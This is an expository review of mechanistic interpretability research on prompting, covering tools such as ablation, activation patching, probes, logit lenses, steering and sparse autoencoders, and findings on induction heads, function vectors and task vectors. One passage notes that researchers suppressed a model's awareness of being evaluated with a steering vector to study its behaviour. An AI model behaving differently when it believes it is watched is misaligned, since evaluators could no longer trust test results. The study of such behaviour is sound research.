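# Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Prompting, Instruction Following and Zero-Shot Performance

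## What is to be explained, and what would count as a mechanistic explanation?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. The same network can translate, summarise or answer questions depending on the prompt a user writes, with no change to its weights (the numbers fixed in training). Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how computations inside such a network produce its behaviour. Its most detailed results on prompting concern prompts that contain worked examples of a task, usually one with a one-word answer. But in much everyday use, a person states a request without examples and the model returns several paragraphs, sometimes with its reasoning written out. It is an open question whether the same tools and mechanisms also explain how models respond to these requests.

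### One task, four prompts

The task of naming a country's capital is small enough to write in all the relevant ways.

| Prompt type | Prompt | What specifies the task |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | France: Paris; Japan: Tokyo; Kenya: | The pattern that the examples share |
| Instruction | Name the capital of Kenya. Answer in one word. | A request in ordinary language |
| Bare query | The capital of Kenya is | The wording of an unfinished sentence |
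| Step-by-step request | What is the capital of Kenya? Let's think step by step. | A question, plus a phrase that calls for intermediate steps |

In-context learning here means performing a task inferred from worked examples in the prompt, as in the first row of the table. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more broadly, for any new or improved performance that relies on information in the prompt, including reasoning traces. Most of the table would qualify under that definition, which would hide the differences between its rows.

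Instruction following means carrying out a natural-language request, including any constraints on format, length or content. The instruction in the table has two parts, a task and a limit of one word, and a model can satisfy either without the other. Zero-shot performance is performance without worked examples, so the term covers both the instruction and the bare query. Researchers also use a barer prompt, "Kenya:", which specifies no task. This is a useful baseline because if a model continues it with "Nairobi" only after an experimenter alters something inside the network, the alteration supplied the task.

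Chain-of-thought prompting means getting a model to write intermediate steps before its answer, using either a phrase like the one in the table or worked examples that include steps. These written steps are called the reasoning trace. A model needs no steps to name Kenya's capital, but they can help if it is asked for the capital of the country in which Mombasa lies. It may first write that Mombasa is in Kenya and then that Kenya's capital is Nairobi. The word "Kenya" is then in the text, where later computation can use it. But the model may also have linked Mombasa to Nairobi internally before writing anything, so the trace may not match the underlying computation.

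All four prompts can lead to the answer "Nairobi", and presumably all require the model to retrieve the same fact. They differ in how they specify the task and in what else the model must do, such as stopping after one word. Correct answers alone cannot show how much machinery the prompts share. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that two models with identical inputs and outputs may run radically different computations. Similarly, one model may use different computations to reach the same answer from two prompts.

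### The transformer

Nearly all of this research concerns transformers, the dominant design for language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words; "The capital of Kenya is" comes to about five. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and keeps one such vector per token through all its layers. That running vector is the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds to it twice, first through a set of attention heads and then through a feedforward layer (also called an MLP):

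$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. Layers only add to the stream, so the vector at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything the heads and feedforward layers have added so far. Most interpretability tools use this sum, because it lets a researcher change one term and observe the effect. The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that complicates the picture slightly and comes up again below in the discussion of self-repair.

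Attention heads move information between tokens. From the residual stream, a head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for that token and each one before it. The match between query and key determines how much weight an earlier token gets:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{Q^\top K}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

The softmax function turns the raw match scores into shares that sum to one, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the dimension of the head's vectors. The head then adds a mixture of the values, weighted by these shares, to the current token's residual stream. In the bare query, the model makes its prediction at the token "is", whose starting vector contains nothing about Kenya or capitals, so heads have to bring that information over from earlier tokens.

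A feedforward layer works on each token separately. It projects the token's vector into a much larger space, applies a simple nonlinear function and projects the result back. According to Barez and colleagues, attention roughly serves to route information, while feedforward layers transform it and often retrieve facts. For the capital task, Anwar and colleagues cite work in which middle and late feedforward layers played a key role in retrieving the right item.

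After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by an "unembedding" matrix, which yields a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Another softmax converts the logits into next-token probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. A one-word answer can therefore come from a single pass through the network, while a reasoning trace of 300 tokens takes 300 passes, each of which can draw on all the preceding text.

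A base model has been trained only to predict the next token. A post-trained model is the same network after further training to follow instructions or preferences. Reasoning models go through an additional stage, usually reinforcement learning, that leads them to write long traces unprompted. These differences matter when comparing prompts. For example, Anwar and colleagues report that instruction tuning makes information in the prompt less likely to override associations the model learned in training. A mechanism found in a base model may not survive post-training, so researchers need to check whether it does.

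### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Barez and colleagues set two conditions for a mechanistic analysis. It must examine the model's internals, such as its weights, its components or its activations (the numbers it computes on a given input). It must also support causal claims, which in practice means intervening on those internals and measuring what changes. Many explanations take the form of a circuit, which is a graph of connected components claimed to carry out a behaviour. A circuit can describe how the model performs a whole task, based on a dataset of prompts, or how it processes a single prompt.

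*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it. The paper divides the work into three steps, which are decomposing the network into parts, describing what each part does and validating the descriptions. The tools below mainly help with decomposition and description, although the interventions among them also help with validation.

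### The general tools

**Ablation** removes a component's contribution and measures how much the model's performance drops. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros. This is crude because later layers may never have received zeros from that component in training, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a set of prompts, so it removes only what varies across the set. The choice of set therefore matters for questions about prompting. If every prompt asks for a country's capital, the average still contains whatever the component contributes to identifying the task, and the ablation removes only information about which country the prompt names. To remove the task information too, a researcher has to average over prompts for many different tasks. A large drop in performance shows that the model depended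 on the component in that setting, but is little evidence of what the component does.

**Activation patching** copies an internal activation from one run into another. Suppose a researcher runs the model on "The capital of Japan is" and measures the logit for "Nairobi" minus the logit for "Tokyo", which comes out at −4. On the Kenya version it is +4. The researcher then repeats the Japan run, but with one head's output at the last token copied from the Kenya run, and the difference rises to +2. With $M$ for the measured quantity, the share of the gap that the patch recovers is

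$$\frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{Japan}}}{M_{\text{Kenya}} - M_{\text{Japan}}} = \frac{2-(-4)}{4-(-4)} = 0.75$$

These numbers are invented, but the measure is standard in circuit research. Barez and colleagues warn that it can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and that it becomes unstable when the two runs barely differ. Patching can also detect only what differs between the two prompts. Changing Japan to Kenya isolates the country, while comparing "The currency of Kenya is" with "The capital of Kenya is" isolates the task. Comparing prompt types is harder because a list of examples and an instruction differ in length, and their tokens don't match up one to one. The natural place to patch is the last token before the answer, but this may miss what happens at other tokens.

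**Path patching** replaces the signal along one connection and leaves the rest of the receiving component's input unchanged. It can show that a head in layer 10 affects the answer through a particular head in layer 15, whereas activation patching would show only that the layer-10 head matters. However, there are many connections to test. One automated method, ACDC, works backwards from the output and prunes each connection whose patch changes the result by less than a chosen threshold, which requires a separate run for each connection. Edge attribution patching estimates the effects of all connections from two forward passes and one backward pass, by multiplying each connection's change in activation by the gradient of the measured quantity. This linear approximation can be inaccurate where components interact.

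A more basic limit is that most current circuit-discovery methods, according to Barez and colleagues, identify the computation behind one specific token, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to analyse. "Nairobi" is a convenient target for such methods, but an instruction to write four polite sentences has no single token at which the model succeeds or fails. In a reasoning trace, an intervention that changes one early word also changes the text that all later passes receive, so its effects on the computation and on the text are hard to separate.

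A **probe** is a simple classifier, often a linear one, that researchers train to read some property from activations. For example, they might train one to tell capital prompts from currency prompts at layer 12. High accuracy shows that the information is available there, but not that the model uses it. The instruction prompt also contains the word "capital", so a probe could score well by picking up a trace of that word without detecting any representation of the task. A common check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the real probe. If the difference is small, the probe's own capacity to fit patterns may account for its success. To get causal evidence, researchers must intervene along the direction the probe has found.

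The **logit lens** applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at intermediate layers, as though the computation stopped there. For the bare query, it could show the layer at which "Nairobi" becomes a leading candidate and the layer at which it ranks first. But intermediate vectors may not be in the format that the unembedding matrix decodes, so an answer may be present well before the lens detects it. The tuned lens corrects for this with a learned transformation at each layer, though training it to match the final output can hide intermediate steps. A recent variant, the Jacobian lens, instead estimates how an activation tends to influence later output. In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was most informative between roughly 38% and 92% of the network's depth. All these lenses decode to single tokens, so they are better suited to detecting an answer like "Nairobi" than an instruction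 like "answer in one word".

**Steering** adds a vector, scaled by a coefficient, to the residual stream during generation. Researchers often obtain the vector by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another, for example prompts that a model refuses and matched prompts that it answers. Function vectors are steering vectors that researchers build from the outputs of attention heads on worked examples. Successful steering shows that a direction can influence behaviour, but not that the model ordinarily uses it, since the added vector may affect several features at once or work through a route that plays no part in normal processing. Barez and colleagues add that a direction found on one task, model or set of prompts may fail on another.

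**Sparse autoencoders** address a problem with the parts themselves. Heads and layers are units of engineering, and Sharkey and colleagues argue that networks do not divide naturally along those lines: single neurons respond to unrelated things, and so do single heads. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation $h$ as a weighted sum of a few of them:

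$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

The $\phi_i$ are the directions, and most of the weights $\alpha_i$ are zero for any given input. People can often label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. The rewriting is approximate, and what it leaves out may matter. Separate training runs can also produce different features, and Barez and colleagues caution that many features may play no causal role. A related method, the cross-layer transcoder, replaces the feedforward layers with sparse features and lets researchers draw a graph of how these features influence each other on one prompt. The graph takes the attention pattern as given, so it can trace what happened to information that a head brought from "Kenya" but not explain why the head attended there. This is a serious omission when the question is how a model picks out the task from its prompt.

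### Testing an explanation

Suppose these tools point to twenty attention heads as the circuit for naming capitals. The necessity test ablates those heads and measures the share of performance lost. The sufficiency test replaces all activations outside the circuit with reference values, such as those from a run on a corrupted prompt, and measures how much performance remains. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at the same time, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. They cite no study for that range, so it is best treated as an expert rule of thumb.

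Both scores need a baseline. Removing any twenty heads may do some harm, so researchers should also ablate random sets of twenty and report the difference. They should also test other behaviours, because if the same ablation ruins the model's grammar, the heads were not specific to capitals. Barez and colleagues complain that published work often omits such baselines and reports hand-picked examples on which a method does well.

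Prediction is a more demanding test. An explanation built on one set of prompts should let researchers predict what the model will do on others, including paraphrases and unfamiliar countries. Barez and colleagues propose measuring how much more accurately people predict the model's behaviour on new inputs when they have the explanation than when they do not. For the four prompts, if twenty heads identify the task in a list of examples, researchers can ablate the same heads when the model receives an instruction. If the model fails on both prompts, and ablating random heads does less damage, that would be evidence that both prompts use the same mechanism. If the model still answers "Nairobi" to the instruction, either the explanation covers only examples or other parts of the model have compensated for the ablated heads.

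That last possibility, in which other components compensate when a researcher ablates one, is called self-repair or the "hydra effect". Suppose a head directly adds 3 to the logit for "Nairobi", which a researcher can calculate because the residual stream is additive. We would expect ablating the head to lower the logit by 3. If the logit falls by only 1, later components have supplied the other 2. A head that did almost nothing in the normal run may now retrieve the capital, or a component that usually suppresses the leading answer may suppress it less. Some of the compensation may not involve backup components, because layer normalisation rescales the vector, so removing one large contribution increases the effect of the others.

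Self-repair makes a small drop after ablation hard to interpret, though a large drop still means that the model depended on the component. When the drop is small, the component may do nothing, or it may do a great deal and have a substitute. To distinguish these cases, researchers can compare the component's direct contribution with the total change, ablate suspected substitutes together with it, or hold later components at their normal values while testing a path. Self-repair can also cause false negatives when researchers compare prompt types. An instruction may give the model more routes to the task than a bare list of examples does. Removing one route would then do less harm under the instruction, even if the model normally relies on that route under both prompts.

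### The question as it stood in 2024, and how much understanding to ask for

Anwar and colleagues divided explanations of in-context learning into two groups. In the first, models match the prompt to patterns acquired in training, for instance by inferring which familiar task it resembles. They objected that these explanations covered only learning from demonstrations, although models also learn from other material in a prompt, such as interactive feedback, and can take on several tasks in sequence. In the second, a transformer runs its own learning algorithm inside its activations. There was good evidence that this is possible, including a proof that a transformer with 2L layers can simulate L steps of gradient descent, the standard training procedure, on a small network. But the experiments used simple problems such as linear regression, researchers disagreed about which algorithm the transformers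 had learned even on those problems, and nobody had established that ordinary language training produces anything similar.

Anwar and colleagues judged interpretability techniques neither scalable nor general enough to fill the gap with an overall account. They considered the techniques useful for what they called "scenario-based" understanding, which means finding the circuits that matter when a researcher restricts both the prompt's structure and the task. The capital task was one of their examples. They left open whether the theories could be extended to the full range of behaviour, how a model learns from explanations or reasoning patterns, what difference prompt style makes, and how training to follow instructions changes the mechanisms. The four prompts above allow researchers to test much of that list, since each is a separate scenario but all require the model to retrieve the same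 fact.

How good an explanation must be depends on its purpose, and the field is divided on this. Barez and colleagues describe an "ambitious" programme that seeks to reverse-engineer a model completely. Its advocates argue that partial understanding cannot rule out hidden failures, and they want circuits shown to be necessary and sufficient under strict causal tests. They concede that current tools fall far short of this, and the work is sometimes prohibitively expensive for large models. A "pragmatic" programme seeks only understanding that helps with a defined problem. For example, researchers found a steering vector that suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being evaluated, and used it to examine how the model behaved without that awareness. They did not need to know how the awareness arises.

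The survey does not choose between the programmes, which is reasonable for a field with so many purposes, but neither standard quite fits a comparison of prompts. Complete understanding is out of reach even for "The capital of Kenya is", so requiring it would end the inquiry immediately. Control alone is too weak, because a vector that makes a model name capitals might work equally well after an instruction and after a list of examples, even if the model normally handles the two differently. The comparison needs an intermediate standard that requires a mechanism to be described precisely enough to predict what will happen on a type of prompt other than the one on which researchers found it.

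## What have the tools found about learning from examples in a prompt?

To complete the prompt "France: Paris; Japan: Tokyo; Kenya:" with "Nairobi", a model has to infer the relation from two pairs and apply it to a new country whose capital does not appear in the prompt. Researchers have proposed two kinds of attention head to explain how it does so. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it. Function vector heads carry a representation of the task to the token where the model produces its answer. Induction heads were long the leading explanation, but later ablations suggest that function vector heads matter more for tasks like this one.

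### How an induction head copies

In a sequence of unrelated words in which one recurs, such as "lamp river stone lamp", an induction head promotes "river" as the next word because "river" followed "lamp" the first time. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that token forward. The residual stream at "river" then holds the information that the token is "river" and that the token before it was "lamp".

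In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the current token, the second "lamp". It computes each earlier token's key from what the previous-token head wrote there. At "river", the previous-token head stored the identity of "lamp", so the query matches that key and the induction head gives "river" most of its attention. The value from "river" adds that token's identity to the current token's residual stream, which raises the logit for "river".

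Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that a single layer could not do this, because "river" and the second "lamp" share no information until an earlier head moves it. They trained a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each and no feedforward layers, to recall labels from a list of item–label pairs. They could then read the mechanism from its weights: the first layer attended to the previous position, the second matched the query against what the first had retrieved, and the output layer turned the retrieved label into a prediction. They also proved that, under idealised conditions, training a simplified version of the model changes only 19 parameters. Three of these, one for each step, were enough to form an induction head.

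Weights are much harder to read in models with feedforward layers, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). The tokens are random so that knowledge of language cannot help. This definition allows for different implementations. In GPT-2, they saw signs that an earlier head looks up the position of the current token's previous occurrence, and that the induction head then attends to the position after it.

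Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, turn the attention part of this definition into a score. They give the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again, written $r_1 \dots r_{50}\, r'_1 \dots r'_{50}$, and add up the attention that a head pays to the right places:

$$S_I = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

Here $a_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$ is the attention from a token in the second copy to the token that followed the same token in the first. The score is this attention divided by the total attention, so it lies between 0 and 1, and it is averaged over 1,000 random sequences. A head that always put 80% of its attention on the right token would score 0.8. The score does not measure whether the head also copies.

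### The case that induction heads drive in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. They used "in-context learning" in a broader sense than here, to mean that a model predicts tokens late in a text better than tokens near its start, whether or not the text contains worked examples. They measured it as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token.

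They tracked this score through the training of 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, the score changed abruptly early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Before that window, the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats easier to predict than the 50th (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). Afterwards it was about 0.4 nats easier, meaning the correct token got about 1.5 times as much probability. Induction heads formed in the same window. The models also became better at predicting repeated phrases and worse at predicting text where a familiar phrase continued differently. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs" has so far preceded only "Dursley", they became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter".

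Two changes that coincide may have a common cause, so the researchers also intervened. They altered the architecture so that each head's key could combine information from the current token and the one before it, which normally requires a previous-token head in an earlier layer. One-layer models, which normally show neither induction heads nor the abrupt improvement, now showed the improvement, and two-layer models showed it earlier. When the researchers ablated induction heads in small models without feedforward layers, almost all of the measured in-context learning disappeared. They considered the ablations only suggestive for small models with feedforward layers, and they did not ablate heads in their full-scale models. Their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models was therefore correlational, as they acknowledged. They also suggested that models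 might instead learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, with induction heads as only one result.

After the abrupt change, Olsson and colleagues' score was about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters. Large models are far better at picking up tasks from examples, so a score that does not distinguish them from tiny ones probably measures something else. The researchers found that large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text, but the score only counts from the 50th token.

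Literal copying also doesn't solve the capital task. At the last colon of "France: Paris; Japan: Tokyo; Kenya:", an induction head that copied literally would promote "Paris" and "Tokyo", which followed the earlier colons. Olsson and colleagues expected large models to have looser versions that match on similarity, and found some in their 13-billion-parameter model. One head that met their strict definition also helped with translation, by attending to the word in an earlier English or French sentence that matched the next word needed. Another handled invented lines such as "July bird: 0" and "gray strawberry: 3", in which the number encodes the combination of categories. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. But these are a few hand-picked heads, and the translation and labelling prompts both contained something useful to attend to. The capital prompt doesn't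 contain "Nairobi", so some part of the model has to specify what to retrieve about Kenya.

### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for a representation of the task itself. They averaged the residual stream at the last token over many prompts with examples of antonyms. They then gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, a prompt containing only a new word and added this average at layer 12. The model produced the word's opposite 24.3% of the time. The residual stream evidently contained information about the task mixed with much else, so they searched for the attention heads that carry the task information.

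For each task $t$, they collected a set $P_t$ of prompts with correct examples on which the model ranked the right answer first. They then averaged the output of each head at the last token, where $a_{\ell j}$ is head $j$ in layer $\ell$:

$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

The average mainly keeps what the prompts share, including the task. Next, they shuffled the answers in each prompt so that the pairs no longer followed the rule. They ran the model on a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$, replaced one head's output with its average from the good prompts, and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer $y$. This is the head's causal indirect effect:

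$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] \;-\; f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $f(\tilde p)[y]$ is the probability that the model assigns to $y$. As an invented example, suppose the shuffled prompt is "France: Tokyo; Japan: Lima; Peru: Paris; Kenya:" and the model gives "Nairobi" a probability of 0.10. Replacing the head's output raises the probability to 0.16, so the effect is 0.06. If the same head has an effect of 0.02 on a second shuffled prompt, its mean effect on the capital task is 0.04. If its mean effect on antonyms is 0.02, its average indirect effect over the two tasks is 0.03.

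Todd and colleagues ranked all heads by this average over many tasks and kept the top ones as a set $\mathcal{A}$. They kept 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J and 100 in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

The same heads are used for every task, and only their average outputs differ between tasks. In GPT-J, these heads are mostly in the early-middle layers and attend mainly to the answers in the examples, such as "Paris" and "Tokyo".

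The shuffled capital prompt keeps the list format and still has cities as answers, so a head that passed on only that information would behave much the same under the original and shuffled prompts and score near zero. Using a shuffled prompt for comparison therefore favours heads that carry the relation between inputs and answers.

Todd and colleagues tested each vector by adding it to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. They used prompts with shuffled answers and prompts that contained only the query. The results below are averages over six tasks, including naming capitals, and cover only queries that the model had answered correctly with ten good examples. They therefore show how much of the model's success with examples the vector restores.

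| Model | Shuffled answers | Shuffled answers, vector added | Query only | Query only, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The query-only results are more informative because those prompts give no clue to the task. On 34 further tasks, these results were somewhat lower, at 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the antonym of x 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% with it.

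Boosting a list of likely answers explains some of the vector's effect for capitals and almost none of it for antonyms. When the researchers decoded the capital vector with the unembedding matrix, the top tokens were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. They then built substitute vectors that decoded to the same top 100 tokens as the originals. For capitals, the substitute reached 58.1% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for the original. For antonyms, it reached only 4.8%, compared with 48.2%. The vectors also lost most of their effect when added in late layers. A vector that wrote answers directly into the output should still work there, so function vectors more likely trigger computations in the layers that follow.

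Some vectors could be combined by arithmetic. Todd and colleagues took the vector for copying the last item of a list, added the vector for naming the first item's capital and subtracted the vector for copying the first item. With the resulting vector, GPT-J named the last country's capital with 60% accuracy, against 32% with ten worked examples. But the same method for translating the last item into French reached 6%, against 45% with examples. They did not claim to have fully explained in-context learning. They found a representation that is sufficient to start many tasks, but did not show that the model depends on it when it has good examples.

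### Task vectors

Independently, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that a model first compresses the examples into one vector and then applies that vector to the query. With $S$ for the examples, $x$ for the query and $T$ for the transformer, the claim is that

$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \theta(S))$$

where $\theta(S)$ is the task vector and $f$ is the rest of the computation, which no longer consults the examples. This is not obvious, since every layer of a transformer can attend to both the examples and the query.

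Their prompts had the form "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". They replaced the real query, "Corn", with a dummy query such as "Plum" to keep it out of the vector they would extract, then saved the entire residual stream at the final arrow after a chosen layer. Next, they ran the model on "Corn →" alone and overwrote the arrow's residual stream at that layer with the saved vector. Across 18 tasks and several models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this kept about 80–90% of the accuracy the models achieved with the examples in the prompt. Without the vector or the examples, accuracy was 10–20%.

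A task vector is the whole state of one token at one layer and replaces what was there, whereas a function vector includes only the output of selected heads and is added to the existing state. A task vector is simpler to obtain but does not show which components produced it. Todd and colleagues found that adding a plain average of the residual stream at a fixed depth raised GPT-J's accuracy on a bare query only to 9.5%. Hendel and colleagues had more success, but they replaced the state at whichever layer worked best, so the figures are not comparable.

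Hendel and colleagues also gave LLaMA examples of one task and inserted the vector for another, to test which the model would follow. When the examples changed verbs to the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. When the examples showed picking the last item of a list and the vector was for picking the first, it picked the first 78% of the time. This is stronger evidence for their account than the bare-query test, because the model could see the examples and mostly did not follow them. However, all 18 tasks had one-token answers, and the researchers did not explain how the model builds or uses the vector.

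### Which heads matter more

Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2 and one Llama 2 model. They gave every head an induction score and a function vector score, which is the causal indirect effect averaged over tasks, and took the top 2% on each score to represent each kind.

The induction heads and function vector heads had no overlap in seven of the models and shared 5–15% in the others. But their scores were related. In most models, a typical function vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and a typical induction head ranked about as high for function vectors. This complicates ablation, because removing the best induction heads also removes some of the capacity to carry function vectors. Earlier studies had found that ablating induction heads reduced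 accuracy on tasks with examples, and Yin and Steinhardt initially found the same.

They then repeated the ablation with what they call exclusion. When ablating induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% for function vectors, and vice versa. They removed between 1% and 20% of all heads, using mean ablation over a mixture of tasks. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt. Eleven tasks came from Todd and colleagues and had been held back when scoring the heads, and the other eight were new.

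With exclusion, ablating induction heads in models above a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function vector heads still reduced accuracy sharply, and the gap between the two effects widened as the models grew. The two kinds of head had similar effects only in the smallest model, which had 70 million parameters.

The result reversed when Yin and Steinhardt used the measure from Olsson and colleagues, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads did more damage than ablating function vector heads, although the gap shrank as models grew. The two measures test different abilities. A long text repeats names and phrases, so a model that can copy them will predict the 500th token better. In the capital task, the model must produce a word that isn't in the prompt. Olsson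 and colleagues had distinguished these two senses of in-context learning and chosen the broader one, but later researchers often treated their result as an explanation of learning from examples.

The comparison calls for caution. Yin and Steinhardt selected function vector heads for their causal effect on the correct answer in prompts with examples, but selected induction heads for how they attend to random tokens. Heads chosen by the first criterion are more likely to affect accuracy on similar prompts. Testing on held-back tasks reduces this advantage but does not remove it. Function vector scores were also very low in Llama 2, the only model outside the Pythia and GPT-2 families. Adding function vectors to the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model did not restore its accuracy, as it did in most other models.

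Other heads may also compensate for those removed. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a small two-layer transformer to label images from two examples and found several induction heads that did the same work. The strongest could reach about 98% accuracy with every other head in its layer switched off, but removing it lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point because the weaker heads together made up for its loss. Yin and Steinhardt removed up to a fifth of all heads, which leaves fewer substitutes, but the function vector heads they kept might still have done some induction.

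Training may explain why the scores are related. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function vector scores had high induction scores earlier in training, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. They conjecture that learning induction helps models learn the more complex function vector mechanism. But some function vector heads never had a high induction score, and nobody has yet prevented induction heads from forming to see whether function vector heads still develop.

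Accuracy on prompts with examples began to rise when induction heads appeared, long before function vector heads appeared. So copying by induction heads may help models learn from examples early in training, even if large models depend on it much less by the end.

### Does the model run a learning algorithm?

How the heads build a task vector from examples remains unclear. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. Anwar and colleagues discussed the more ambitious proposal that the transformer runs its own learning algorithm. The evidence for it comes mainly from small transformers that researchers train from scratch on linear regression. Each prompt lists pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ generated by a hidden rule $y = w \cdot x$, with a new $w$ for every prompt, and the model must predict $y$ for a new input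 $x_q$.

Gradient descent would start from a guess of $w = 0$ and adjust it to reduce the squared error. After one step of size $\eta$, the new guess is $\eta \sum_i y_i x_i$, which gives the prediction

$$\hat y_q = \eta \sum_i y_i \,(x_i \cdot x_q)$$

An attention head without the softmax can compute the same sum, with $x_q$ as the query, each $x_i$ as a key and each $y_i$ as a value. For example, let the pairs be (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input 3 and the step size 0.2. The prediction is then 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which is correct for the rule $y = 2x$. (The numbers are invented.)

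*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) reports that one such layer, after training, matched a step of gradient descent almost perfectly. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that one step is the best solution available to a single such layer. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that fuller transformers instead learn a second-order method, which also uses the curvature of the error.

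It is doubtful that any of this carries over to language models. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that the regression models are trained only on prompts of examples, whereas language models acquire in-context learning from ordinary text. They also found that worked examples and actual gradient descent changed LLaMA-7B's output probabilities in different ways. *A Review of In-Context Learning Hypotheses for Automated AI Alignment Research* summarises a structural objection from Deutch and colleagues. In a single pass through the network, each layer can use only what lower layers have computed, but gradient descent on the whole model adjusts each layer using information from the layers above it.

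### When the task representation appears, and how much it covers

The experiments with function vectors and task vectors mostly examined the last token before a short answer. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) asked whether the task representation exists at other tokens and whether it lasts through a longer answer. They used Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters and repeated the main experiments on Qwen3 models. Each example in their prompts had a line starting "Q:" and a line starting "A:". Like Hendel and colleagues, they copied the residual stream at one token into a prompt without examples and measured accuracy.

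The copied state restored performance on the task when it was taken at the colon after "A", just before the answer. For 12 of 14 simple tasks, it worked better when the source prompt had more examples. The exceptions involved counting the colours or fruits in a list of three words. With 32 examples in the prompt, the models became much better at counting, but the copied state recovered less than half of that accuracy. Counting may require the model to track intermediate results, which one token's state at one layer might not capture.

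States from the other formatting tokens, such as "Q" and the line break before "A", restored almost nothing on most tasks. Yet a linear probe could identify the task almost perfectly from any of them, even among tasks that shared a vocabulary. Information about the task was present throughout the prompt, but usually only the state just before the answer could make the model perform it. Li and colleagues call this a "just-in-time" representation. However, states from some other tokens partly restored the task when the researchers inserted them at the final colon.

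Li and colleagues next tested answers with several parts. Some tasks applied one rule to three words in turn, and others required a different rule for each word, such as turning "hot, Kenya" into "cold, Nairobi". The state from the final colon supported the complete answer on some repeated tasks and operations over whole lists. On mixed tasks it typically supported only the first part, so in this example the model would produce "cold" but fail to name the capital. The researchers found representations of the later parts at the commas before them. But inserting the states from the commas alone did not fully restore those parts either, so they infer that the information is spread over the colon and the commas.

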